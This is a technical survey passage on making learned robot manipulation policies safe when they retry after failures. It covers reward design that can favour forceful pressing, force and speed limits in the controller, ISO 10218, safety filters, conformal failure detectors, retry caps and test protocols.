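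3. Pick the alternatives with the highest estimated value, and train the policy for ten small updates to prefer them to the failed chunk. This takes seconds.
4. Try again, with small random changes to the actions.

The robot needs feedback only on whether the attempt succeeded. Successful retries can later be used as training data, so the policy can keep what it learned.

The simulated results separate the benefit of learning from that of simply having more attempts, up to five per run:

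| Average success rate | Six ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | Three RoboMimic tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Policy | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| With plain retries | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| With Bellman-Guided Retrials | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| With *FAR* | 63.4% | 70.9% |

Plain retries account for roughly 70% of *FAR*'s 17.6-point improvement over Diffusion Policy. Learning from the failure adds another four to six points, which is still useful. On a real arm, *FAR* gained 11.7 points over Diffusion Policy, or seven more successes in 60 runs (20 on each of three tasks).

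### How a success reward can favour pressing

In another of Du and colleagues' tests, the robot had to turn the handle of a tool cabinet. The original policy often got stuck because it pushed too close to the pivot, where turning the handle took "excessive force". After pulling back, the robot often pushed further from the pivot, where it had more leverage. If the handle needs a torque of 2 newton-metres, pushing 2 cm from the pivot takes 100 newtons, while pushing 10 cm away takes 20.

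Here the gentler motion was also the more successful one. Reinforcement learning can make things worse when the forceful motion succeeds more often. Suppose a plug has caught on the rim of a socket, and the policy is equally likely to do either of the following:

| Response | Success rate | Peak force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep pressing until the plug goes in | 80% | 60 N |
| Back off and try again | 70% | 15 N |

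With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.75, so pressing has an advantage of +0.05 and backing off has an advantage of −0.05. A standard update multiplies each action's probability by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and a larger β makes the update smaller, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.05, the probability of pressing rises from 50% to 88% after one round and 98% after two.

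A binary label can be harsher. If the threshold is zero, pressing is labelled positive and backing off negative, so a policy that always receives the positive label would learn to press every time. If the threshold is below −0.05, both responses are positive, so the label favours neither.

Penalizing time adds to the problem. Suppose a reward like RECAP's deducts one point per step and 1,000 points for failure, and that pressing takes 50 steps while backing off and retrying takes 150. With failure rates of 20% for pressing and 30% for backing off, pressing loses 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 250 points on average, and backing off loses 150 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 450. Backing off would have to succeed 90% of the time to match pressing.

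In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning without force or touch sensors learned to slide an object to its target with a large force. Adding a touch-based reward greatly reduced such unnatural solutions. Force or touch sensing also raised the success rate, so gentler contact needn't reduce performance.

### The penalty that reverses the ranking

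Suppose the reward deducts λ points for every newton of peak force above 20 newtons. Pressing exceeds this level by 40 newtons and backing off doesn't exceed it at all. Backing off wins if

$$0.8 - 40\lambda < 0.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda > 0.0025 \text{ per newton}$$

At λ = 0.005, pressing scores 0.6 and backing off scores 0.7. Under the reward that deducts points for time, the force penalty has to close a gap of 200 points instead of 0.1, which takes more than 5 points per newton. A penalty that is large enough under one reward can therefore be far too small under another.

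The same penalty can also fail on a different contact. If pressing succeeds 95% of the time on a looser socket, with the same forces, λ has to be above 0.00625 to prevent pressing, and a policy trained with 0.005 would go back to it. A penalty discourages force but doesn't limit it, and PAC-ACT still exceeded 60 newtons in some episodes after training with one.

A reward that penalises average force can also understate brief impacts. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) penalises the difference between the actual and desired force, and adds a steeper penalty above a threshold. Both terms use the average force over one interval between policy decisions. If that interval were 50 milliseconds, an impact of 200 newtons lasting 5 milliseconds would count as only 20 newtons. Penalising the peak force instead would account for the full impact, though peak forces in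 a rigid simulation can be unrealistic.

Alternatively, a success could count only if the force stays below a limit. *ReForce* (2026) evaluates robot hands this way, with a limit of 1 newton for grasping a paper cup and 3 newtons for using tongs. Used as a reward in the plug example, this criterion would favour backing off if more than one in eight successful presses exceeded the limit and backing off never did. But a failed attempt at 500 newtons would score the same as a gentle failure, so the reward would still need a penalty for force in failed attempts.

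### What the recovery studies measured

RECAP, HABC, ReCoVLA, *FAR* and Bellman-Guided Retrials all evaluate actions by success, progress or time, and none of them takes contact force into account. Their main results don't report contact force either, so their higher success rates don't show whether the robot presses harder or more gently than before, or just as hard, when it recovers.

Some of their design choices may still affect force. *FAR* and Bellman-Guided Retrials move the arm away before the next attempt, which releases any force that has built up. ReCoVLA penalises large corrections, but even a small correction can add a lot of force against a rigid surface. ReCoVLA also ends real trials if the robot collides with something it shouldn't touch, but this doesn't catch a hard push on the right object.

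Physical Intelligence warns in a footnote that strengthening the effect of RECAP's label too much can make actions extreme and lead to "aggressive behavior", so the company adjusts the threshold instead. The warning is about the choice of actions, not measured force, but an extreme position target during contact can also make the robot push hard.

A team that uses RECAP could use force readings to set the labels without adding them to the policy's inputs. It would record force during practice and label a chunk negative if the force exceeds a limit, even when the run succeeds. The same rule should apply to human corrections. The policy could then learn to press less in situations it can recognise from its images and joint readings. It would also need force readings as an input while it runs to react to a jam that looks like a seated plug.

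## Limiting what the robot can do off its demonstrations

Penalizing force during training makes the robot press hard less often, but it doesn't limit how hard the robot can press. Enforcing a limit requires a safeguard between the policy and the motors that works whatever the policy outputs.

Some of the available limits depend on more assumptions than others. The table lists them roughly from firmest to weakest.

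| Limit | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clip on the target offset | A ceiling on the steady force at the gripper | The stiffness setting and the measured position are correct |
| Speed limit | A ceiling on the impact force | The engineer knows the arm's effective mass and the hardest surface it can hit |
| Workspace limit | The gripper stays out of a region | The calibration is right and the arm can brake in time |
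| Barrier filter | The robot never enters a set of unsafe states | The sensors and the motion model are right, and a safe action always exists |
| Learned filter | Nothing about the real robot | Its estimates are right in the current state |
| Failure detector | A ceiling on false alarms in successful runs | New successful runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Retry cap | A ceiling on the number of attempts | The software recognises every attempt |
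| Instruction to the policy | Nothing | The policy has learned to obey it |

### Clipping the target

Because the steady force under impedance control is stiffness times offset, a force limit is also a limit on the offset:

$$\text{largest offset} = \frac{\text{maximum force}}{\text{stiffness}} = \frac{60\ \text{N}}{2{,}000\ \text{N/m}} = 3\ \text{cm}$$

In every control cycle, the controller compares the policy's target position with the arm's measured position. If they are more than 3 cm apart, the controller moves the target towards the arm until the distance is 3 cm. A target 20 cm below the tabletop then makes the arm press with 60 newtons instead of 400. This limit doesn't require a camera, a force sensor or any information about the table. It must run at the controller's rate, because the arm can hit something halfway through an action chunk.

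The clip also slows the arm in free space if the controller's damping acts on the arm's own speed. With a damping of 200 newtons per metre per second, a 60-newton limit on the spring force caps the arm's steady speed at 0.3 metres per second. A 10-newton limit would cap it at 0.05 metres per second, so a tight limit is practical only near contact.

This protection is weaker for contact further up the arm. If the gripper is 60 cm from a joint, 60 newtons at the gripper correspond to 36 newton-metres of torque at that joint. If the forearm hits a shelf 20 cm from the joint, the same torque produces 180 newtons against the shelf. A separate torque limit on each joint helps, but it should exclude the torque needed to support the arm's own weight, or the arm will sag.

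A force sensor allows a more direct limit. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) describes a controller that moves its target in small steps, 1,000 times a second, and never faster than a set speed. The controller multiplies each step by the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, in newtons, between the force at the wrist and a limit. This factor drops from 0.96 at a margin of two newtons to 0.1 at a tenth of a newton. If the force exceeds the limit, the target moves backwards until the force falls.

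Li and Brock tested the controller on an arm approaching a door lock at 2 centimetres per second, with force limits of 5 and 10 newtons. The controller held the intended contact force at stiffness settings from 500 to 2,500 newtons per metre. An engineer can therefore set the force directly without retuning the stiffness for each task.

The slow approach probably made this easier. At 2 centimetres per second and a stiffness of 2,500 newtons per metre, the force rises by 50 newtons per second, so it takes 40 control cycles to rise the last two newtons to the limit. At 25 centimetres per second, it takes about three. A wrist sensor does not detect a collision at the elbow, so the joint torque limits are still needed.

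### The force of an impact

The clip limits how hard the arm pushes once it has stopped. When a moving arm hits something, the force comes mostly from the arm's momentum. If the surface acts like a spring, the kinetic energy ½*mv*² turns into spring energy ½*kx*², and the peak force *kx* is

$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx v\sqrt{m\,k}$$

Here *v* is the speed at contact, *k* is the contact stiffness and *m* is the effective mass, meaning the mass the surface has to stop. The effective mass depends on the arm's pose and direction of motion, and includes anything in the gripper. The following peaks are for an effective mass of 5 kg and three illustrative contact stiffnesses.

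| Contact stiffness | 2 cm/s | 10 cm/s | 50 cm/s | Fastest speed that stays below 60 N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, 5,000 N/m | 3 N | 16 N | 79 N | 38 cm/s |
| Firm, 100,000 N/m | 14 N | 71 N | 354 N | 8.5 cm/s |
| Hard, 1,000,000 N/m | 45 N | 224 N | 1,118 N | 2.7 cm/s |

An arm with a correct 60-newton clip can therefore hit a firm table with 354 newtons. The controller can do little to reduce the impact force, because it peaks about 11 milliseconds after contact with the firm surface and 3.5 milliseconds after contact with the hard one. If the controller pushes with its full 60 newtons throughout the impact, it can raise the 71-newton peak to as much as 153. Real joints and grippers flex, which usually lowers the peak, so the formula is better for choosing a cautious speed than for predicting a sensor reading.

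A speed limit of 8.5 cm per second everywhere would make most robots too slow to be useful. The engineer can apply the limit only in the last 10 cm above the table. Lowering the gripper through that zone would then take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.2. The robot regrasps a fallen cup in the same zone, so the limit covers that motion even though nobody planned it.

The limit should apply to the arm's measured speed as well as the target's, because the stretched spring can throw the arm forward when a jammed part comes loose. Even with critical damping, the least that prevents overshoot, a 3 cm offset accelerates a 5 kg mass to about 22 cm/s, fast enough to hit a firm surface with 156 newtons of force.

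### Workspace limits

A workspace limit keeps the gripper inside a permitted region. If the table's height is known, the controller can reject any target more than 5 mm below it, which limits the steady downward force to 10 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. This limit is much tighter than the general clip, but it gives no extra protection to a plate or a hand lying on the table.

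The boundary needs a margin for braking. An arm moving at 50 cm per second, with a 50-millisecond delay before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, travels 5 cm before it stops. The boundary check also has to cover whatever the robot is holding, since a 30 cm spatula can cross the boundary while the gripper is well inside it.

It is better to let the allowed region cover every place where a regrasp would be acceptable, with speed and force limits strict enough for all of it, than to draw the region tightly around the demonstrated paths. A tight region would stop the gripper from reaching a cup that has rolled away, so the robot would stall in some cases where it could have recovered.

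### Contact with people

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation. ISO published the current edition of Part 2, *Robotics*, in February 2025.

The requirements for robots that work alongside people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The new Part 2 of the standard incorporates most of them, according to its final draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024). ISO hasn't withdrawn the older document, and the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) listed it in mid-2026 as published, last confirmed in 2022 and due for revision. In Europe, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the new standard, gives March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. A team starting a project now should work from the 2025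 edition.

The consultancy IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration under the new standard. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person comes closer. In power and force limiting, the person and the robot may touch, but the installation must keep the contact harmless.

For this third type, an annex gives limits for two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something, and the force can last. Transient contact is a brief blow from which the person can move away. The offset clip mainly limits quasi-static contact, and the speed limit mainly limits transient contact. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance rather than requirements. The 60 newtons used here are an example and don't come from the standard. Whether a force injures someone depends on the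 part of the body and the contact area. At the same force, a metal edge touching 1 square millimetre exerts a hundred times the pressure of a pad touching 1 square centimetre.

Two points in the final draft matter particularly for learned policies. The first is that only an application, not a robot, can qualify as collaborative. An application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task program, so an arm that is acceptable with a sponge may be unacceptable with a knife. Retraining the policy would therefore seem to change the application, even if the hardware stays the same.

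Second, the risk assessment has to consider contacts between people and moving parts. The published standard covers intended use and misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. Nobody can list every untrained recovery in advance, so the assessor can instead assume that the gripper may reach any permitted point at the highest permitted speed while holding the most dangerous permitted object. The assessment then depends on the controller's limits rather than on the policy's usual path.

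Those limits then have to meet the standard's performance requirements for safety functions. A clip that runs in the same program as the neural network is unlikely to meet them, because it can crash together with the policy. The team would need to rely on limits in the robot's certified safety controller and treat its own, tighter clip as an addition.

Much of the current interest in VLAs is in household robots, which Part 2 doesn't cover. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access, and it doesn't address the hazards of an arm travelling on a mobile base. ISO notes that the principles in ISO/TS 15066 can be useful in other areas of robotics, but following them for household robots is voluntary.

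### Filters that override actions

A safety filter can be more selective than a controller limit, which applies equally to every direction and object. The filter checks each action before the robot executes it and changes only those that would lead to an unsafe state.

One kind of filter uses a barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the unsafe ones. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

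$$h(x_{t+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

where *x* is the state and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *h* is the distance from the gripper to a person's hand, minus a margin of 5 cm, and γ is 0.1. When *h* is 100 mm, the next step may use up at most 10 mm of it. When *h* is 10 mm, the next step may use up only 1 mm. If the policy commands 15 mm towards the hand at the first distance, the filter shortens the motion to 10 mm, while a sideways motion passes unchanged.

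If the condition holds at every step, *h* never becomes negative. This applies on and off the demonstrations, because the proof doesn't refer to the policy. The guarantee requires the robot to know where the hand is, to predict where its own action will take it, and always to have an action that meets the condition. It no longer holds if the gripper blocks the camera's view of the hand, or if the person reaches in faster than the arm can retreat.

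Barrier functions work better for distances than for contact forces. When a gripper touches a hard surface, the force can go from zero to far above the limit between two steps of the filter, so there may be no warning and no action left that satisfies the condition. The offset clip and the speed limit are better ways to limit force.

It is also hard to write a formula for how close the robot is to some unsafe outcomes, such as spilling a full cup. A learned latent filter uses neural networks instead. One network compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second predicts how an action would change these numbers. A third estimates whether the robot could still avoid a failure from the predicted state. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the filter replaces the action with one that has a better estimate.

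Each of these networks can be wrong in an unfamiliar state. The first may assign almost the same numbers to a gripper closed on a cup and a gripper closed on nothing, because the difference hardly mattered in its training data, and the others then evaluate the wrong situation. Suppose the filter intervenes when an action's estimated value is below 0.2, and an unsafe action has a true value of −0.1. If the estimate is off by at most 0.1, the filter always intervenes. If the error grows to 0.4 away from the training data, the estimate can reach 0.3 and the action passes. Any proof about such a filter is about the learned model, so it applies to the robot only where the model is accurate.

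The filter could treat every unfamiliar state as unsafe, for instance by flagging states where several copies of the networks disagree. But recovering from a slipped grasp often starts in an unfamiliar state, so a strict filter would block the regrasp and leave the robot stalled. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot move in such states under tighter controller limits, such as a maximum force of 15 newtons instead of 60.

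Overrides can also stall the robot when the policy repeats the same forward command and the filter blocks it each time. The software should log every override and treat a long series of them as a failure.

### Detecting a failure while the robot runs

A failure detector computes a score during the run without changing the policy's actions. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. The detectors described here use conformal prediction to set the threshold from the scores of earlier successful runs.

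In the simplest version, the engineer records the highest score in each of *n* successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all *n* + 1 runs were equally likely to occur in any order, the chance that its score exceeds the threshold is at most 1/(*n* + 1). This limits false alarms to about 2% of successful runs when *n* is 50, but the best possible limit with ten runs is about 9%.

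The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that a similar guarantee for missed failures would need a calibration set of failed runs. Those failures would have to resemble the ones the robot will have later.

Agia and colleagues built Sentinel, which combines two detectors. The first, STAC, uses the overlap between consecutive action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight, it predicts the other eight again in the next chunk. STAC samples many chunks at each prediction, measures how much the distribution over the shared actions has changed, and adds up these changes over the run. The total rises quickly if the policy keeps switching between two plans.

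A policy may carry an empty gripper to the shelf without wavering. STAC alone caught 44% of simulated failures of this steady kind. Sentinel's second detector, a vision-language model, uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. With both detectors, Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, and the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

In the real-world test, where a robot had to push a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failed runs, the vision-language model detected nine, and the two together detected all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures across all their tests. The vision-language model they used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to answer. Newer models may be faster, but in 14 seconds a target advancing at 2 cm per second could end up 28 cm inside an obstacle, so the offset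 clip has to keep the contact safe until the model answers.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns what observations look like in successful runs and gives unusual ones a high score. The threshold for flagging a failure varies over the run because some stages normally look more unusual than others. The best scoring methods reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, and random guessing gives 50%.

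If a policy fails in 10 of 100 runs, a detector that catches 76% of failures and leaves 76% of successful runs uninterrupted will catch seven or eight failures and interrupt about 22 successful runs. Roughly three out of four alarms are then false, which makes the detector less useful than the 76% figure may suggest.

Xu and colleagues also found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. That could be a serious weakness after a missed grasp, because the gripper would also be closed at that stage of a successful run. In their examples, though, the alarm went off when a part slipped out of the gripper.

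*SAFE* (2025) computes a failure score from the internal features of a VLA, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. A small network trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks produces the score, which takes less than a millisecond per prediction. On simulated tasks absent from the training data, the better version reached a ROC-AUC of 78 out of 100, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. The best competing method reached 74.

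In two of the examples in *SAFE*, a VLA misses its grasp but goes on to the placing motion, and the failure score computed from its features crosses the detection threshold. So the features can contain information about a failure even when the VLA doesn't act on it. A detector of this kind can directly test whether a policy is carrying on after a missed grasp, provided its training runs include enough missed grasps.

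The results of the three methods aren't comparable because the tasks and measures differ, and where they overlap, they don't fully agree. Xu and colleagues reran STAC on their own simulated tasks and found that it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their best score.

Some failures can be detected without a learned model. Li and Brock compare the contacts the robot makes with those it should make at each stage. If a part never drops into its hole, or the gripper closes further than it could around the object, their software registers a failure. Such checks detect only the failures someone has defined, but their errors are easy to understand.

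### When calibration runs stop being representative

Exchangeability can still hold when the policy drifts within a run, because the threshold already accounts for drift if the policy drifted in the same way during calibration. The assumption fails when the robot drifts into states that the calibration runs never reached, perhaps because of new objects, a moved camera or a retrained policy.

Xu and colleagues saw this on real robots. They calibrated the detector on ordinary towel-folding and cleaning runs, then started the robot with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. With some scores, the detector flagged most of the new runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions improved the results, but a team can only do that for conditions it has already encountered.

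Agia and colleagues found the same problem in detectors that measure how much an observation differs from the calibration data. On a simulated box-closing task with unfamiliar box sizes, these detectors raised a false alarm in every successful run. STAC raised none in 93% of those runs, since an unfamiliar box doesn't necessarily make the policy's actions inconsistent. Detectors that monitor the policy's actions may therefore be more reliable under drift than those that check for unusual images. *SAFE* deliberately calibrates on one set of tasks and tests on others, so its conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply there either.

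STAC could also interrupt a recovery that was about to work, because it adds up its score over the whole run and compares the total with a fixed threshold. A run with two retries may last twice as long as a clean one and accumulate twice the total. Including successful runs with retries in the calibration set would prevent some of these false alarms, but it would also raise the threshold and delay other alarms. Alternatively, the detector could restart the sum after each retreat and use a separate counter to limit the retries.

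### Whether stopping is safe

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something safe to do next. The effect of freezing the current target, the obvious choice, depends on what the arm is doing.

| Situation | Effect of freezing the target | Better response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty gripper in free air | The arm stops | Freeze |
| Pressing on a rigid object | The force stays where it was | Bring the target back to the arm, then retreat |
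| Trapping a person's hand | The hand stays trapped | Release the force and let the person push the arm away |
| Carrying a full cup | The cup stays up while power and grip last | Keep the grip closed and lower the cup slowly onto a clear surface |
| Holding a pan over a flame | The food keeps heating | Turn off the heat or call a person |

Resetting the target to the measured position removes the pushing force, but some of that force may be holding up a load. If the controller underestimates the load by 1 kg, at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the arm sits about 5 mm below its target, and that offset supplies the missing force. Resetting the target once makes the arm sink another 5 mm, and resetting it in every control cycle makes the arm keep sinking until it meets something.

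Cutting the power can be worse, because although brakes may hold the arm, a suction cup can lose its vacuum and some grippers open without power. The industrial standard covers position holding, loss of power and gripper design in separate clauses, which a table in the BSI edition links to European legal requirements on power failures, falling objects and moving loads. An integrator should test each kind of stop with the gripper holding the heaviest object it will handle.

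The software therefore has to check whether the robot is holding something before choosing a response. The distance between the fingers or the load on the wrist shows this more reliably than the policy's own estimate of the task stage. The software should also discard the rest of the current chunk of actions, because the scene may have changed by the time the robot resumed them, perhaps half a minute later.

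### Capping the number of retries

A retry cap is easy to program. After a set number of failed attempts, the robot stops trying and carries out its safe response. If each attempt has probability *p* of causing harm, and the attempts are independent, the probability of harm over *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a risk of 2% per attempt, five attempts carry a total risk of 9.6%. Keeping the total below 5% would require a cap of two attempts.

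The risk may also rise with each attempt, for example when each failure pushes the cup closer to the table's edge. The last column below is calculated with the risk doubling each time.

| Attempts made | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk if it doubles each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 50.6% |

Most runs don't use all five attempts. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, the robot makes 1.65 attempts on average, and only about 3.3% of runs involve harm. But the runs that reach the fifth attempt are mostly the hard ones, where another try is least likely to succeed and perhaps most likely to cause damage. That is a good reason to choose a low cap even when the average risk looks acceptable.

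A cap on attempts works only if the software counts them correctly. Attempts are easy to count when the gripper opens and closes over the same spot. But a robot that keeps pressing a plug against the rim of a socket makes a single attempt that never ends, so the cap also needs a time limit on contact. The software should also count attempts per object rather than per run of the policy, because otherwise every restart gives the robot a fresh set.

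### Telling the policy not to press hard

A VLA takes written instructions, so a user could add "do not press hard". No published test appears to have measured whether this makes the VLA press less hard during a retry. The force studies compare policies, sensors and rewards, and the recovery studies leave the instruction unchanged.

The phrase will probably have little effect. Labels in robot datasets usually name the task and seldom describe how hard the operator pressed, so the policy has few examples from which to learn what the phrase means. Without a force input, the policy could at most move more slowly or aim less deep. It would also have to apply the phrase in a state that no demonstration contains. However, π0.7 accepts a prompt that asks for behaviour without mistakes, which suggests that a VLA can learn to follow instructions about how to move if its training data carry matching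 labels. Nobody seems to have added such labels for contact force.

As a first test, the engineer could start the robot many times from the same jam with each of three instructions: the ordinary one, the ordinary one plus "do not press hard", and the ordinary one plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The irrelevant sentence is a control, because any change in wording might alter what a VLA does. If only "do not press hard" lowers the force, the policy is responding at least partly to the meaning of the restriction.

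Even good test results cover only the situations tested. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, argues that learned policies offer "weak guarantees about what will happen and why", and enforces restrictions outside the policy. His system, LIMP, uses language models to translate an instruction into explicit constraints, such as reaching the sofa without entering a certain area. A planner must then satisfy these constraints, and a person can inspect the translation. The robot can still do the wrong thing if the translation or the planner's model of the room is wrong.

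The same approach could work for force. A language model could translate "do not press hard" into a limit of 15 newtons, show that number to the user and pass it to the controller, which would tighten its clip from 3 cm to 7.5 mm. The controller would then enforce the limit during a retry, as it would any other clip. If the language model can only lower the engineer's limit, a misunderstanding can make the robot too weak for its task but can't make it press harder than the engineer's limit allows.

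## Testing drift, recovery and force before deployment

A force clip limits how hard the robot can press after a slip. Testers still need to run trials, logging force in every one, to find out how often the cup slips, whether retries work and how close they come to the force limit. Many of these trials have to start from a failure, because ordinary runs produce few retries.

### Deciding what counts

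Before the first trial, the team freezes the policy and controller settings and writes down the success criteria. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated over the table and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of the three authors watching, two called this a failure and one called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else judge the runs, because this exposes vague wording.

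Success could mean that the cup stands upright on the shelf, with the gripper open, within 60 seconds. The plan also needs a force limit, say 30 newtons at the gripper, and the same retry limit as in deployment, say two.

Counting retries requires a definition of an attempt. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (Xu, Sun and Zou, 2026) defines an attempt as starting when a finger touches the object and ending when the fingers have been off it for 0.3 seconds. Software can apply this rule, but the rule misses attempts in which the gripper closes on empty air. It also needs a time limit, as does a retry cap. For the cup, an attempt could start when the gripper comes within 5 cm of it. The attempt would fail if the gripper moved 10 cm away without the cup, dropped it later or took longer than 10 seconds to lift it.

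### Ordinary starts, recorded failures and disturbances

| Trials | Set-up | What they test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | New layouts like those in deployment | How often the policy misses, and what it does next |
| Own failures | Arm, gripper and cup back where a logged failure left them | Recovery from the policy's real mistakes |
| Moved object | Someone slides the cup 5 cm while the arm is reaching | Reaction to a change during a chunk |
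| Forced slip | Software opens the gripper for a second as the lift begins | Reaction to losing the cup |
| Blocked path | Someone puts a padded block in the arm's way | Whether the arm stops, retreats or pushes |

The recorded failures come from development runs. To recreate one, the team moves the arm to the logged joint positions and places the cup by matching the live camera image to the logged one. A policy that uses past images also needs the images from just before the failure. A jam is harder to recreate because the force can change while the arm hardly moves. The team can back the arm off and replay the last second of commands to recreate the contact.

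The test should exclude any failure for which the training data contain a correction. *Mulligan* (2026), which presents a method for choosing what data to collect on a robot, keeps its 50 real-world test starts separate from all the starts it uses for collection. The team should also drop failures it can't recreate reliably, and do so before seeing how the policy handles them. A recreated failure counts as the first attempt, so the robot has two attempts left.

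The real-robot tests of *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), a failure-recovery method, shift either the gripper or the object and keep the object within reach. The moved-cup trials should also keep the cup within reach. The forced slip resembles the one in FRBench. The timing of the disturbances should vary, with some coming just after an action chunk begins. If the block stays in the way, the robot passes the test if it stops or backs off while staying below the force limit.

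The controller limits and any run-time failure detectors stay on, as in deployment, but the log should also include the policy's target before clipping. Under a 20-newton clip, a target 2 cm inside the table and one 20 cm inside it produce the same steady force, but the policy that set the deeper target depends much more on the clip.

### The measures

- First-attempt success is the share of trials in which the robot succeeds without a failed attempt.
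- Success after a retry is the share of trials with a failed first attempt that still end in success.
- Time off the demonstrations is the share of a trial that the robot spends far from every demonstrated state.
- Peak force per episode is the highest contact force in the whole trial, whether or not the trial succeeds.
- Force by attempt number is the highest force in each attempt, grouped into first, second and third attempts.

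Time off the demonstrations needs a definition of "far". The engineer can describe each state by the gripper's position, the gap between the fingers, and the cup's position and tilt relative to the gripper, with each number divided by its usual spread. Let *d*(*s*) be the distance from state *s* to the nearest state in the training demonstrations, and choose a threshold *d*\* that held-out demonstrations exceed 1% of the time. For a trial with T logged states,

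$$\text{time off} = \frac{\text{number of states with } d(s_t) > d^*}{T}$$

If 150 of 600 states exceed the threshold, the robot spent 25% of the trial outside the states covered by the demonstrations. A high percentage can be acceptable, since a robot has to leave those states to pick up a fallen cup. In a trial without a failed attempt or a disturbance, a high percentage is a sign of drift.

Comparing force between first and second attempts across all runs can mislead, because only runs in which the first attempt failed reach a second, and these may involve awkward contacts from the start. Comparing the two attempts within the same run largely avoids this selection bias.

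*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, proposes that every evaluation record include contact-force limits, slip and object damage. Publishing the peak force of every episode would be even better, because readers could then resolve contradictions like the one between PAC-ACT's median peaks and its episode shares. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest scoring each run by how far it is from breaking a written rule. With a limit of 30 newtons, a run that peaks at 28 scores +2 and one that peaks at 41 scores −11, so readers can see near misses.

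### Successes by attempt

*Dr. Grasp-RL* shows how much a single success rate can hide about retries. Xu and colleagues trained a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand to lift objects, then tested it on 5,031 new ones from ten starting states each. An episode lasted up to 20 seconds, and the scene stayed as a failed grasp had left it. They report the share of successful episodes that needed one, two, three or more attempts. Multiplying these shares by the overall success rate gives percentages of all episodes:

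| Policy | First attempt | Second | Third | Later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 79.1% | 7.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 92.1% |
| Student | 71.0% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 88.1% |
| RobustDexGrasp, an earlier method | 61.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 61.8% |

The student beats RobustDexGrasp by about 26 percentage points, and nearly 17 of those come from retries. Some of the gap may come from differences in the test setup, because the earlier methods used their own starting positions and rules for ending an episode.

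Later attempts produced fewer successes. Of the episodes in which the student did not succeed on its first attempt, it succeeded on the second in 32%, and on the third in 19% of the remainder. The success rate per attempt may be higher, since some episodes probably ended before another attempt. With a limit of three attempts, the student's total success rate would be about 84%. Because the total depends on the retry limit, a test needs the same limit as the deployed robot.

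These figures don't show how often a policy trained on human demonstrations would recover, because the student learned to copy a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, including the teacher's actions after failed grasps. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* provides a better reference for such policies, but its sample is small. π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 opportunities, which gives a 95% interval from about 17% to 50%. Six of the eight recoveries came from a single task, packing snacks into a box.

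### Different failures behind one success rate

A policy can also fail before retrying matters, by reaching for the wrong object. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested SmolVLA and π0.5 on picking a named object from five on a simulated table. Besides success, it recorded whether the robot grasped anything and whether the gripper ended within 5 cm of the right object. Each row below covers 100 episodes.

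| Policy and object positions | Success | Grasped anything | Ended near the right object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA, each object within its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm regions, familiar pairings of object and region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm regions, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| π0.5, 12 × 16 cm regions | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5, anywhere on the table | 6% | 15% | 16% |

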